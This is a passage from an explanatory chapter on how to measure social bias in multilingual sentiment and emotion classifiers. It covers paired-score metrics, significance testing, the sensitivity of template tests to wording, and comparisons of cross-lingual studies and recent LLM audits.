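| C | 28 lower by three points for the minority, 24 higher by three points | 0.12 | 1.56 | 2.16 |

System A makes minor errors that might not matter to a company averaging thousands of reviews. System B occasionally turns the best score into the worst, which could matter a lot to the person whose review is scored wrongly. The mean absolute gap distinguishes C from the others but not A from B. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps vary, distinguishes all three, but it doesn't show which scores changed.

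To tell many small score changes from a few large ones, an auditor needs a table of paired scores. The rows are the possible scores with the majority term, the columns are the possible scores with the minority term, and each cell contains the number of pairs with that combination. An unbiased system has all its pairs on the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. System A would have 12 pairs right beside the diagonal, and system B would have three in a far corner. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez found a similar contrast between two Chinese models with mean gender gaps of similar size. They judged the model whose scores mostly changed by a single point to be better than the one whose scores often jumped between the extremes.

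In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade the range from −0.12 to 0.12 on their graphs, but they call this choice arbitrary and warn that a gap inside the range may still be unacceptable. The range is also rather wide, because it is based on the 3% from the 2018 competition. That figure came from averaging each direction separately, and a mean gap over all pairs would have been smaller.

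### Comparing several groups at once

A test with six religions has 15 possible pairs of groups, and one with 17 nationalities has 136, so auditors need measures that cover all the groups together. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, showed that 22 published measures of bias are versions of three basic comparisons: one group with another, one group with a background such as the average, and all the groups at once. Levy and colleagues use two of these measures for their five-language test. The spread of scores across the groups is

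spread = (1/n) × Σ SD[p(j, 1), p(j, 2), …, p(j, m)]

where n is the number of templates, m is the number of groups, and p(j, 1) is the score of template j when it names group 1. SD is the standard deviation of the scores for one template. The distance of a single group g from the average of all groups is

distance of g = (1/n) × Σ [p(j, g) − average(j)]

where average(j) is the mean score of template j across all the groups.

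Suppose a template scores 0.7 when it names Christians, 0.6 for Jews and 0.5 for Muslims. The average is 0.6, the groups' distances from it are +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the spread is about 0.08. If a second template scores Christians at 0.5, Jews at 0.6 and Muslims at 0.7, every group's average distance over the two templates is 0, but the spread is still 0.08. Spreads cannot cancel out across templates, but they don't show which group is worse off, so the two measures work best together.

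In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) inserted the names of controversial public figures into real online comments. They measured how much each comment's score varied with the name, using both the standard deviation and the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. For their sentiment system, which scored comments from −1 to 1, the average range was between 0.36 and 0.42 depending on the source of the comments, while the average standard deviation was only 0.07 to 0.08. The range depends only on the two most extreme names, and adding names can widen it but never narrow it. It is therefore useful for finding the worst case, but hard to compare between tests that use different numbers of names.

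A group's distance from the average depends on which other groups are in the test. Adding several groups that a system scores highly raises the average and makes the other groups appear worse off, even though their scores haven't changed. Levy and colleagues therefore also compare each minority religion directly with the majority religion of the language's speakers.

Czarnowska and colleagues found arithmetic problems in some widely used measures. Two of them add up the differences across groups without dividing by the number of groups, so testing more groups produces a higher bias score. Ratios can also make a small difference look large. If a system misreads 0.1% of sentences about men and 0.3% of sentences about women, the error rate for women is three times as high, but the difference is only one sentence in 500.

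### Labels and continuous scores

Some systems give users only a label, in which case an auditor can compare positive classification rates:

positive classification rate = sentences labelled positive ÷ all sentences about the group

If a system labels 60 of 100 sentences about Hindus positive, and 54 of the 100 matching sentences about Muslims, the rates are 60% and 54%. The sentences differ only in the group they mention, so the rates should be equal. Rates for texts that the groups wrote themselves needn't be equal, because one group may have had more to complain about.

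Labels conceal many differences in the underlying scores. If a system labels a sentence positive when its score is at least 0.5, a pair scored 0.95 and 0.55 gets the same label despite a gap of 0.4, while a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49 gets opposite labels despite a gap of only 0.02. Prabhakaran and colleagues estimated that, in a system that detects toxic comments, changing a pronoun to a name could flip the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the cut-off.

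Das and colleagues tested 38 Bengali models by comparing scores and by comparing labels. Using scores, they found significant bias in 32 models for gender, 32 for religion and 29 for nationality. Using labels, they found it in only 9, 12 and 9. They therefore recommend comparing scores. But some of the difference probably comes from their statistical tests. Their test for scores compared the two sentences in each pair directly, while their chi-squared test for labels ignored the pairing and compared only the totals for each group. A paired test for labels exists and might have found more biased models.

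Which measure matters more depends on how people use the system. If a moderation tool deletes comments labeled negative, a score gap harms nobody unless it changes a label. Even small gaps will affect the results of a company that averages scores over thousands of reviews. Czarnowska and colleagues advise auditors to report at least one measure of each kind.

### Combinations of groups

A system could treat Black women differently from what its treatment of Black people and its treatment of women would suggest. Câmara and colleagues look for this kind of intersectional bias with a Beta regression, a statistical model for quantities that lie between 0 and 1:

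Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂

Y is the score of a sentence. X₁ is 1 if the sentence is about a Black person and 0 otherwise, and X₂ is 1 if it is about a woman and 0 otherwise. For a white man, both are 0, so the predicted score is β₀. The predicted score is β₀ + β₁ for a Black man and β₀ + β₂ for a white woman. For a Black woman, X₁X₂ is also 1, so the predicted score is β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃. The interaction coefficient, β₃, is the part of the result for Black women that the separate effects of race and gender do not explain.

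For one English model in the study, which predicted the strength of anger, the coefficients were 0.008 for race, −0.021 for gender and −0.028 for their interaction. Race and gender alone would lower a Black woman's score by 0.013 compared with a white man's. The actual drop was 0.041, so the model associated Black women with less anger than its separate race and gender biases implied. This is the opposite of the "angry Black woman" stereotype that the researchers had in mind.

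The interaction term is only part of the effect, though it is easy to misread as the whole. Câmara and colleagues write that all three of their pretrained models predicted less anger for Black women. In the multilingual model mBERT, the interaction was negative, at −0.015, but race added 0.014 and gender added 0.018. The total is +0.017, so the model predicted slightly more anger for Black women than for white men. An auditor should therefore report the total for each combination of groups as well as the interaction.

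How much these coefficients change a score is also uncertain. A Beta regression normally sets the log-odds of the average score equal to the sum, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but Câmara and colleagues print the equation without this step. If they used it, a coefficient of −0.028 lowers a score near the middle of the scale by about 0.007 instead of 0.028.

### Statistical significance and size

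An average gap above zero could be an accident of the sentences chosen. To check this, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a paired t-test, which divides the mean gap by a measure of its uncertainty:

t = mean gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √N)

The further t is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the gap to chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least that far from zero if the true mean gap were zero. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With 219 systems and two tests for each, that rule would produce about 22 false positives if no system were biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided 0.05 by 438, the number of tests, and required p to be below about 0.0001.

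Because N appears in the formula, significance depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the gaps in a test have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 25,396 pairs, as in BIBED's explicit gender test, a mean gap of 0.002 gives a t of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001. This is clearly significant, but the gap is only 0.2% of the scale and would make no difference to most users. With 27 pairs, a mean gap 15 times as large, 0.03, gives a t of only 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.13.

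Levy and colleagues used 27 pairs of sentences in their gender test. They found no significant difference between men and women and suggested that the small number of sentences might be the reason. Their other results support this. The male and female versions of their sentences about race, religion and nationality made another 1,089 pairs, which showed significant gender differences in many of the languages.

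Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated their gender test on the systems from the 2018 competition using only the templates without emotion words, which reduced the number of comparisons from 1,584 to 44. Among the systems that predicted positive feeling, the number with a significant bias fell from 31 to five, but the average differences rose slightly, from 0.020 to 0.025 in favour of women and from 0.014 to 0.017 in favour of men. The systems seemed less biased only because having fewer comparisons made the test weaker.

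Czarnowska and colleagues tested seven attributes. Nationality had the smallest differences, but in one of their models its p-value was about 0.00000000000001. A p-value that small is strong evidence that the model doesn't treat all nationalities alike, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

A confidence interval shows both the size of a bias and the uncertainty of the estimate. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the large test is roughly 0.001 to 0.003, so any bias is negligible. For the small test it is roughly −0.01 to 0.07, which is consistent with no bias and with a bias more than twice as large as the typical difference in the 2018 competition. An auditor who gets the second result should collect more sentences before calling the system fair.

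The t-test also assumes that each pair provides independent evidence, which isn't true of pairs generated from templates. All 1,584 gender comparisons in the Equity Evaluation Corpus come from 11 templates. If a system scores the phrase "found himself in" incorrectly, the same error will affect every pair containing that phrase. Adding more names and emotion words increases the number of pairs and lowers the p-value without testing any new sentence structures.

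### Rewording the templates and retraining the model

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much a template's wording affects the measured bias. They took the seven Equity Evaluation Corpus templates that contain emotion words and wrote 40 variations with much the same meaning. Some variations only added an exclamation mark. Others rearranged the sentence, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion word]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion word] due to the situation". They then trained one sentiment model and tested it for gender bias separately on each template and variation.

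For 13 of the 40 variations, the result differed from that of the original template. Nine no longer showed a significant bias in favour of men, three newly showed one, and one switched to a significant bias in favour of women. The variations on "[Person] found himself/herself in a/an [emotion word] situation" produced all three possible results: a bias towards men, a bias towards women and no significant bias.

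This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a single template, but template tests are still informative. Of the 40 variations, 28 still showed a significant bias towards men and only one showed the opposite. Some of the others may have lost significance even though the gap hardly changed, for example if the p-value moved from 0.04 to 0.06. Some variations also changed the meaning slightly. For example, "I was angry because of his behavior" is a more direct criticism of the man than "He made me feel angry". The overall direction of the bias in this model seems fairly reliable, but its size and the result for any one sentence do not.

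Seshadri and colleagues found that wording had a larger effect in a test where a language model filled a blank with a male or female word. With the template "[person] is [trait]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. The original test used only the "is" template, so its result depended heavily on that choice of verb.

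Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its measured bias. The seed is a number that determines the random initial values of the layer that assigns sentiment and the random order of the training examples. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez found that bias varied substantially between models that differed only in their seed, even though all of them performed about equally well on ordinary reviews. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss these differences in bias.

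Keeping the same seed doesn't fully solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues cite research in which differences between groups varied considerably even across training runs with a fixed seed, and other work showing that the choice of software and hardware can affect groups unequally. Das and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of dataset and pretrained model, so the reversals of bias they attribute to the choice of pretrained model may partly reflect random variation between training runs.

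Auditors usually train each model several times. Levy and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained five versions of each model and took a majority vote on the score for each sentence. The vote gives a steadier estimate, but it measures the bias of five models combined, and a company may well use only one. Publishing the smallest and largest gaps among the five models would show how biased a single model could be.

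When templates are unreliable, Seshadri and colleagues recommend using hand-written test sets if suitable ones exist, or a larger and more varied set of templates if not. Hand-written sets have problems too. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues found unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies in four bias benchmarks. According to Seshadri and colleagues' summary, it was sometimes unclear what a benchmark was supposed to measure. *Bias Beyond English* cites that paper as its reason for usually leaving majority groups unnamed.

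Later tests are also more varied. Czarnowska and colleagues used 60 templates for each attribute, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentences. Prabhakaran and colleagues changed names in 4,000 real comments instead of inventing sentences. *Bias Beyond English* advises auditors to test several paraphrases of every template. They can then calculate a separate gap for each paraphrase and report how many point in the same direction, which is more informative than a single p-value for thousands of nearly identical pairs.

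## What the tests show in different languages

In 2022 and 2023, three research teams published audits of sentiment systems that together covered English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hebrew, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Most of the systems used BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018, or a multilingual model of similar size. Large language models such as GPT and Gemini have since overtaken them, so the individual scores are out of date. The experiments remain useful because the researchers could retrain a model with different text or labels and see how its bias changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-5.2.

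### Systems with and without pretraining

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found more bias in a word-counting classifier than in a pretrained BERT model in every language. Some changes were more extreme than the Japanese example given earlier. In German, the word-counting classifier's rating often changed from very positive to very negative when a sentence named an immigrant group. The BERT model's rating more often changed from neutral to negative, and some of its changes favoured the minority, which lowered its average bias.

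The two classifiers also differed in accuracy. On F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the word-counting classifier scored 0.38 in Japanese and BERT scored 0.62. The difference was smallest in English and German, at 0.12. A classifier that often misclassifies ordinary reviews will also misclassify test sentences, and it may do so more often for some groups than others. Pretraining could therefore reduce bias partly by improving accuracy. This makes no difference to a developer choosing between the two, since BERT was both more accurate and less biased.

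Many of the systems gave lower scores to sentences about men than to sentences about women. The researchers suggest that text associates men with violence and aggression as well as with competence, so a sentiment system can learn a negative association with men even from text that is sexist towards women.

English systems tended to be less biased than those in the other four languages, although the type and amount of training data were the same. However, the English race test uses first names, while the German and Japanese tests name the minority outright and usually leave the majority unnamed, so the result doesn't show that English speakers write with less prejudice. The gender tests are more alike, which makes them safer to compare across languages.

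### When the labels come from another language

To find out how zero-shot cross-lingual transfer affects bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained three kinds of model in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*:

| Model | Pretraining text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The language under test | The language under test |
| Intermediate | Many languages | The language under test |
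| Transferred | Many languages | English |

The intermediate model separates two possible sources of bias, though few developers would build one. It differs from the monolingual model in its pretraining and from the transferred model in its labels. Suppose the mean score gaps were 0.05 for the monolingual model, 0.20 for the intermediate model and 0.25 for the transferred model. Multilingual pretraining would then account for 0.15 of the 0.20 increase, and English labels for the other 0.05.

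The transferred models were usually at least as biased as the monolingual ones, and sometimes far more so. Multilingual pretraining caused most of the change in gender bias in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, while English labels caused most of it in Chinese. Pretraining greatly increased racial bias in German, and English labels increased it in Spanish. It hardly changed in Japanese or English.

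The German result shows that the two sources of bias can also have opposite effects. The intermediate model often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score. Switching from German to English labels made this less common, so the foreign labels reduced the bias. But the transferred model still changed very positive scores to very negative ones often enough to be more biased than the monolingual model.

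The Japanese monolingual model had almost no gender bias. Both multilingual versions were biased against men, but in different ways. The intermediate model mostly changed neutral scores to positive or negative ones, and the transferred model gave too many sentences about women the top score.

Grammar seems to explain some of the gender results. The researchers expected multilingual pretraining to strengthen gender associations in languages with little gender agreement, because the training data includes languages such as Spanish, where many words change form with a person's gender. They expected it to weaken these associations in languages with strong agreement. The results matched these predictions in all five languages. Multilingual models had more gender bias than monolingual ones in English, Chinese and Japanese, and less in Spanish and German. Five matches out of five would happen by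 luck about once in 32 times, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The results do mean that cross-lingual transfer should not be expected to worsen every bias.

Racial bias was more consistent in direction than gender bias, which went both ways. The average racial gap was zero or against the minority in every language and model. The researchers were surprised that racial bias crossed languages, because prejudices about ethnicity tend to be local. One explanation they offer is that some groups face similar prejudice in several countries. German and English speakers may both write negatively about Arabs, but few English texts mention Okinawans. That would fit the increase in racial bias in German and the lack of one in Japanese.

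The three-way comparison has some weaknesses. The transferred model learned from more than two million American reviews, at least ten times as many as the other models did, so both the amount and the language of the labelled data differed. The multilingual model also had 179 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 110 million for each monolingual model, and the researchers fine-tuned it with a learning rate 100 times higher. These differences may explain part of the effect that the researchers attribute to multilingual pretraining.

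Companies often use distilled models, which are smaller models trained to reproduce the behaviour of larger ones. Distillation reduced racial bias in the transferred models and gender bias in the monolingual models, but it increased gender bias in the transferred models for German, Spanish and Chinese. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend that developers consider distilled models, whose F1 scores are only about 0.01 lower on average. Distillation is worth trying, but in a transferred Spanish system it could reduce racial bias while increasing gender bias.

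### Higher scores for the home group

Levy and colleagues asked whether the same groups are at a disadvantage in every language. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and the newer XLM-R, on about 6,600 labelled texts in each of English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew. Before testing for bias, they compared the models' accuracy on 187 film subtitles available in all five languages. XLM-R classified about 82% of the English subtitles correctly and 69% of the Hebrew ones. The researchers analysed Hebrew separately because poor accuracy could be mistaken for a difference in bias.

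The models could label the same sentence differently in different languages. In English, mBERT labelled "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive and the version about an Asian woman negative. In Chinese, it did the reverse. Someone who audited only the English version would have been wrong about which group the model favours in Chinese.

Each language's majority religion scored higher than the others, and no religion did best or worst in every language. Levy and colleagues defined the majority religion as the one that appears most often in the language's Wikipedia, which was Christianity for English, Spanish and Italian, and Buddhism for Chinese. XLM-R scored minority religions 0.05 to 0.12 lower than the majority religion on a scale from 0 to 1. mBERT's gap was only 0.009 for Chinese sentences about women, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

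Nationality followed a similar pattern. These are some of mBERT's scores for sentences about women, given as distances from the average of all 17 nationalities:

| Nationality | English | Spanish | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | +0.032 | +0.060 | +0.031 | +0.011 |
| Indian | +0.077 | −0.039 | +0.003 | −0.017 |
| Mexican | −0.010 | +0.081 | −0.001 | −0.060 |
| Chinese | −0.005 | −0.054 | +0.078 | −0.021 |
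| Italian | −0.013 | +0.023 | −0.034 | +0.118 |
| Russian | −0.045 | −0.079 | −0.039 | −0.042 |

Every nationality with an official language in the test scored above average in that language. Israelis also scored above average in Hebrew. Perhaps people write about their own country in everyday contexts, while foreign countries appear more often in news about wars and disputes. Americans and Canadians scored above average in all four languages in the table, and Russians scored below average. The models and their labelled data predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the invasion cannot explain the low scores for Russians.

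The term "Black" scored below the average for race in every language and with both models. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Spanish sentences about men in mBERT to 0.15 for Chinese sentences about women in XLM-R. But "African American" scored above average. Levy and colleagues suggest that perceptions of the two groups may differ. Vocabulary could also explain the gap, because "black", unlike "African American", is a colour word with many unpleasant uses, such as "black market". The templates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

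Some of the study's figures for the overall spread between groups are hard to accept. The published spread for XLM-R across nationalities is 0.006 for English sentences about women, but the distances for nine individual nationalities, including +0.035 for Canadians and −0.029 for Chinese people, imply a spread of at least 0.016. The directions of the group differences are therefore better supported than any ranking of XLM-R's religious, racial and national biases by size.

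### Adding languages to the training data

To measure how multilingual training data affect bias, Levy and colleagues also compared copies of mBERT, each fine-tuned in one language, with a copy fine-tuned in all five. They made 30 comparisons, one for each combination of language, attribute (race, religion or nationality) and gender of the person in the sentence. The spread between groups was larger in the multilingual copy in 26 of them. The four exceptions were all for race, in English and Italian. On average the spread rose from 0.075 to 0.106, and for nationality it nearly doubled.

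Multilingual pretraining had no such effect. For this test, the team pretrained new BERT models on Wikipedia, some on a single language and others on all five, then fine-tuned each one in a single language. The spread increased in 14 of the 30 comparisons, decreased in 15 and stayed the same in one. The average rose slightly, from 0.072 to 0.074.

Two further experiments help explain the fine-tuning result. The labelled data contained about twice as many positive texts as negative ones, and models fine-tuned only on Chinese or Hebrew gave scores that were too high overall. When the researchers balanced the labels, average scores moved closer to 0.5, the correct average for their templates. This average is separate from the differences in scores between groups.

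They also suspected that the mixture of sources was responsible. The English, Spanish and Chinese texts were Amazon reviews, but the Hebrew texts were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews. When they repeated the experiment with only the three Amazon review languages, the differences in scores shrank. Some of the harm from multilingual fine-tuning therefore probably came from mixing product reviews with political arguments, where nationality and religion come up very differently.

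### Emotions and names in English, Spanish and Arabic

Câmara and colleagues measured the strength of anger, fear, joy and sadness, which is related to sentiment but not the same. They left the pretrained models unchanged and trained a small network on top of each one, because they wanted to measure the bias already in the pretrained models and had few labelled tweets. The resulting systems often predicted emotion poorly. The correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.59 for anger with the English BERT model, but only 0.11 for fear in Arabic with mBERT.

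In the study, the English BERT model predicted more fear in sentences with Arab names than in the same sentences with Anglo names, with a coefficient of +0.037 for Arab names. Its Arabic counterpart, which was pretrained on different text, predicted less fear, with a coefficient of −0.016. mBERT and XLM-R were tested in both languages, and neither reversed direction. The coefficient fell from +0.028 in English to almost zero in Arabic for mBERT, and from zero to −0.002 for XLM-R. The reversal is therefore as much a difference between two models as between two languages.

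Both language-specific models gave higher fear and anger scores to the names less familiar in their language, which were Arab names for the English model and Anglo names for the Arabic one. This resembles the preference for home nationalities that Levy and colleagues found. Sadness doesn't fit the pattern, since both models associated Arab names with more of it. The English BERT model gave Arab names higher scores for all four emotions, including joy, so it may have been reacting to unusual names in general.

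The anger scores described earlier gave little support to the "angry Black woman" stereotype, and the study's other systems gave none. XLM-R showed almost no difference between a Black woman and a white man, and the two simpler systems showed no significant effect. Câmara and colleagues cite psychological research that disputes the stereotype, but even a false stereotype can be common in text. Short sentences containing only a first name may also not bring it out.

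All three pretrained models gave Black names lower scores than white names for fear and sadness. Most systems in the 2018 competition that Kiritchenko and Mohammad audited gave Black names higher scores on the same test sentences. The choice of names can affect the results as much as the choice of system. With the original white names, the English BERT model predicted more fear for women than for men (a coefficient of +0.026), but with the Anglo names from the Latino test, it predicted less (−0.020). The model, the templates and phrases such as "my mother" were the same in both tests, so the change must come from the names.

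### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether racial or gender bias is more common. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found racial bias to be both larger and more widespread. Levy and colleagues found significant differences for race but not for gender. Câmara and colleagues found gender bias most often, followed by racial and ethnic bias. Their tests differed in almost every respect:

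| | Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Levy and colleagues | Câmara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Sentiment from 1 to 5 | Probability of positive sentiment | Strength of four emotions |
| Signal for race or ethnicity | Group terms in German and Japanese, names in English and Spanish | Group terms | Names |
| Size of gender test | 2,880 to 4,928 pairs per language | 27 pairs per language | Part of sets of 8,040 to 8,640 sentences |
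| Labelled training data | 200,000 reviews per language, over two million for transfer | About 6,600 texts per language | A small set of tweets |
| Pretrained models | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Left unchanged |

The result from Levy and colleagues is the easiest to explain, because their gender test was too small to rule out a bias.

The other two studies used different measures of how common a bias is. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues looked mainly at the average gap. Racial gaps went in the same direction more often than gender gaps did, so they cancelled out less in the average. Câmara and colleagues counted significant effects in either direction. The German and Japanese sentences also named a minority explicitly, which may affect sentiment scores more than a first name does.

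The results also depend on which groups are compared. In Câmara and colleagues' test of Black and white groups, race had a significant effect in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and emotion, and gender in eight. In their English test with Latino and Anglo names, ethnicity had a significant effect in three combinations and gender in 11. Gender bias was more common overall largely because of which racial and ethnic groups they tested, so these studies don't show which bias is worse in general.

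The disagreement about training is easier to resolve because the two teams changed different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute most of the extra bias to multilingual pretraining, and Levy and colleagues attribute it to multilingual fine-tuning. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used existing models, whose pretraining differed in sources and vocabulary as well as in the number of languages. Levy and colleagues pretrained their own models on Wikipedia in five languages, which makes the comparison fairer but involves far fewer languages than the roughly 100 used to pretrain mBERT.

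The fine-tuning data also differed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced one language's product reviews with English product reviews. Levy and colleagues combined product reviews with tweets, hotel reviews and political comments, and the differences shrank when they used only product reviews. Both results could be correct, because widely available multilingual models may carry extra bias from pretraining, and mixing unlike sources during fine-tuning may add more. Nobody has tested this by varying both in one experiment.

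### Large language models and sentiment

A large language model can classify sentiment without fine-tuning when prompted to. Levy and colleagues tried this with BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. On the positive and negative sentences about race, it was right 73% of the time in English and 50% in Chinese, the accuracy it would get by giving every sentence the same label. A model that did this would be useless, but it would pass a counterfactual test because it would have no score gaps.

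*Camellia* (2025) had several later, far more capable models classify the sentiment of sentences in Asian languages, then replaced names and other terms associated with an Asian culture with Western ones. The results varied greatly between models. Llama and Gemma, from the American companies Meta and Google, tended to associate the Western terms with negative sentiment. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often associated the Asian terms with positive sentiment, particularly in Indian languages. The developer's nationality explains little of this, but the results fit the older finding that models favour the culture associated with a text's language.

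Language doesn't always have much effect. *BIPOLAR* (2025) measured the sentiment of models' responses to statements about Russia and Ukraine. Changing the language made only a marginal difference, and referring to a person's citizenship had a stronger effect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers politicians, countries and companies in English, Russian and Chinese. The models were most accurate in English in every category. They also made more errors about entities whose scores were far from the average, so bias and inaccuracy tended to occur together. Both audits concern countries or public figures more than ordinary people, so their results may not apply to nationalities or ethnic groups.

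The 2026 audit closest to the earlier sentiment tests is *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which covers English and Swahili. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 pairs of unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each completion as positive, negative or neutral and marked whether it contained a stereotype. Unlike the earlier tests, which measured how a system scores text written by others, this audit measures the sentiment of text that a model writes.

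Overall, each model produced stereotypes about equally often in English and Swahili, but GPT-5.2's rate for race was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Gemini's stereotypical completions were neutral in sentiment about twice as often in Swahili (40.1%) as in English (19.8%). Positive completions were less common in Swahili (13.6%, compared with 28.1% in English), and so, by subtraction, were negative ones (46.3%, compared with 52.1%). The researchers suggest that Gemini writes more blandly in Swahili because it is less proficient in the language.

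The judge may be part of the explanation, because it could label expressive completions neutral if it misses emotional nuance in Swahili. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues gave it English posts about stress and machine translations of them into Swahili. It recognised stress with 90% accuracy in English and 82% in Swahili. A native speaker agreed with 95% of its decisions in a sample of 200, but those decisions were about whether two completions had similar meanings, not their sentiment.

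GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 English sentences and no Swahili ones. Of the refused sentences, 104 were about race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the sentences about a Black person. An auditor who leaves out refusals would compare an incomplete set of English sentences with a complete set of Swahili ones, and most of the missing sentences would be about the groups under study.

The researchers used Google Translate for the Swahili sentences, and native speakers found grammar, tense and vocabulary errors throughout. Zhang and colleagues argue that such translations stay close to English and so would make the two languages look more alike than they are. That is plausible for stilted phrasing, but a wrong word can change a sentence's meaning and make the completions differ for reasons unrelated to bias.

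### Large language models and other decisions

Most of the recent cross-language audits test models on tasks other than sentiment. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin and choose one of five priority levels for each. Some versions of each transcript mentioned a Muslim name or Islamic dress, or described a suspect as a Black man. Others changed a person's gender.

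The average shift in priority, ignoring its direction, was almost the same in English (0.133 levels) and Mandarin (0.128). But the gender shift was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154, compared with 0.079 in English), and the race shift was about twice as large in English (0.109, compared with 0.055 in Mandarin). An audit in either language alone would therefore have underestimated one of these biases in the other language by about half.

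Each attribute was tested with five scenarios, so a single one can have a large influence. In the scenario about a thief who stole only underwear from a laundry room, gender made no significant difference in English but shifted the priority by 0.167 in Mandarin. The more reliable finding is that bias was greater when the situation was ambiguous. The average shift was 0.015 for violent incidents in progress, which all the models rated as urgent, and 0.207 for unclear situations such as loitering. Sentiment tests might show a similar pattern. In the 2018 competition, the average gender differences were slightly larger in sentences without an emotion word, which gave the system less information.

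The direction of a model's preference can vary less between languages than its strength does. Guey and colleagues found the same direction in both languages for nine of their 15 scenarios, opposite directions for three and no shift for the other three. *BiasLab* (2026) reports complete agreement on direction across 12 languages, although strength varied. It covered six workplace topics, including gaps in employment and the use of AI in hiring. Opinions about these may vary less between cultures than attitudes to ethnic groups do.

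*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) tested GPT-4, an older model, in five languages by having it answer multiple-choice questions and match words with social groups. Bias was highest overall in Arabic and Spanish and lowest in English and Chinese. The type of task mattered as much as the language. Age bias was the weakest type of bias in the questions but the strongest in the word matching. A low bias score on one task is therefore poor evidence of a low score on another, including sentiment analysis.

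Translated tests may miss local stereotypes, so Sun (2026) collected 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German for *From Language to Country to Valence*. For each post, each of six models chose ten times between a stereotypical version and one with the identities changed. The score was 0 if a model chose each version five times and 1 if it always chose the same one. A model that always rejects the stereotype therefore also scores 1, so the score measures how consistently a model chooses and not whether it is prejudiced.

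Average scores were 0.250 in English, 0.284 in French, 0.315 in Spanish and 0.319 in German. Tossing a coin ten times would give an average of 0.246, so the English result is barely different from random choice. Sun also compared countries that share a language. The average was 0.220 for posts from Canadian forums and 0.279 for posts from Australian ones, a bigger difference than between English and French. The posts from each country discuss different subjects, so it is unclear whether country, language or subject matter is responsible. Still, the figures suggest that a single score for "English" or "Spanish" is too coarse.

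The writing system can also affect a model's judgements. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) asked GPT and DeepSeek to judge the competence and warmth of people from nine ethnic groups, based on names written in Latin, Chinese or Thai script. DeepSeek ranked mathematical ability almost the same way in every script, with Chinese names at the top and white, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom. GPT's ranking changed with the script, and sometimes nearly reversed when the same names appeared in Chinese or Thai characters.

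These were judgements of people, not sentiment scores, but the result suggests that script may explain some of the difference between English and Arabic in the test described above, where Câmara and colleagues wrote Anglo names in Arabic script. Adding Arabic sentences with the names in Latin letters would help separate the effect of script from that of language. It would also reflect how people write online, where they often mix scripts.

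## Text written by different groups

Counterfactual pairs, such as invented sentences that differ only in "him" or "her", test how a system's output changes with the person a sentence mentions. A hotel chain that analyses its reviews may care more about whether the system is equally accurate for all the guests who write them. To measure that, an auditor has to run the system on real texts by people from different groups and compare its accuracy for each group.

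Men and women may hold different opinions, so unequal average scores for their texts don't prove bias. The auditor needs to know each author's group and the correct label for every text. The counterfactual pairs in a template test don't require correct labels.

A system can pass a test that uses sentence pairs and fail one that uses text written by different groups. Suppose a system ignores names and pronouns but has learned to recognise complaints mainly from blunt examples. It will give both sentences in every gender pair the same score, but it will miss more complaints from whichever group tends to complain politely.

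### Finding out who wrote a text

Writers' own statements are usually the best source of demographic information, where the law allows an auditor to collect them. Profiles on Trustpilot, an international review site, can include the reviewer's gender and year of birth. Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard's *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* proposed using such sites because social media usually lack reliable information about their writers. But not every reviewer fills in these details, and those who do may write differently from those who don't.

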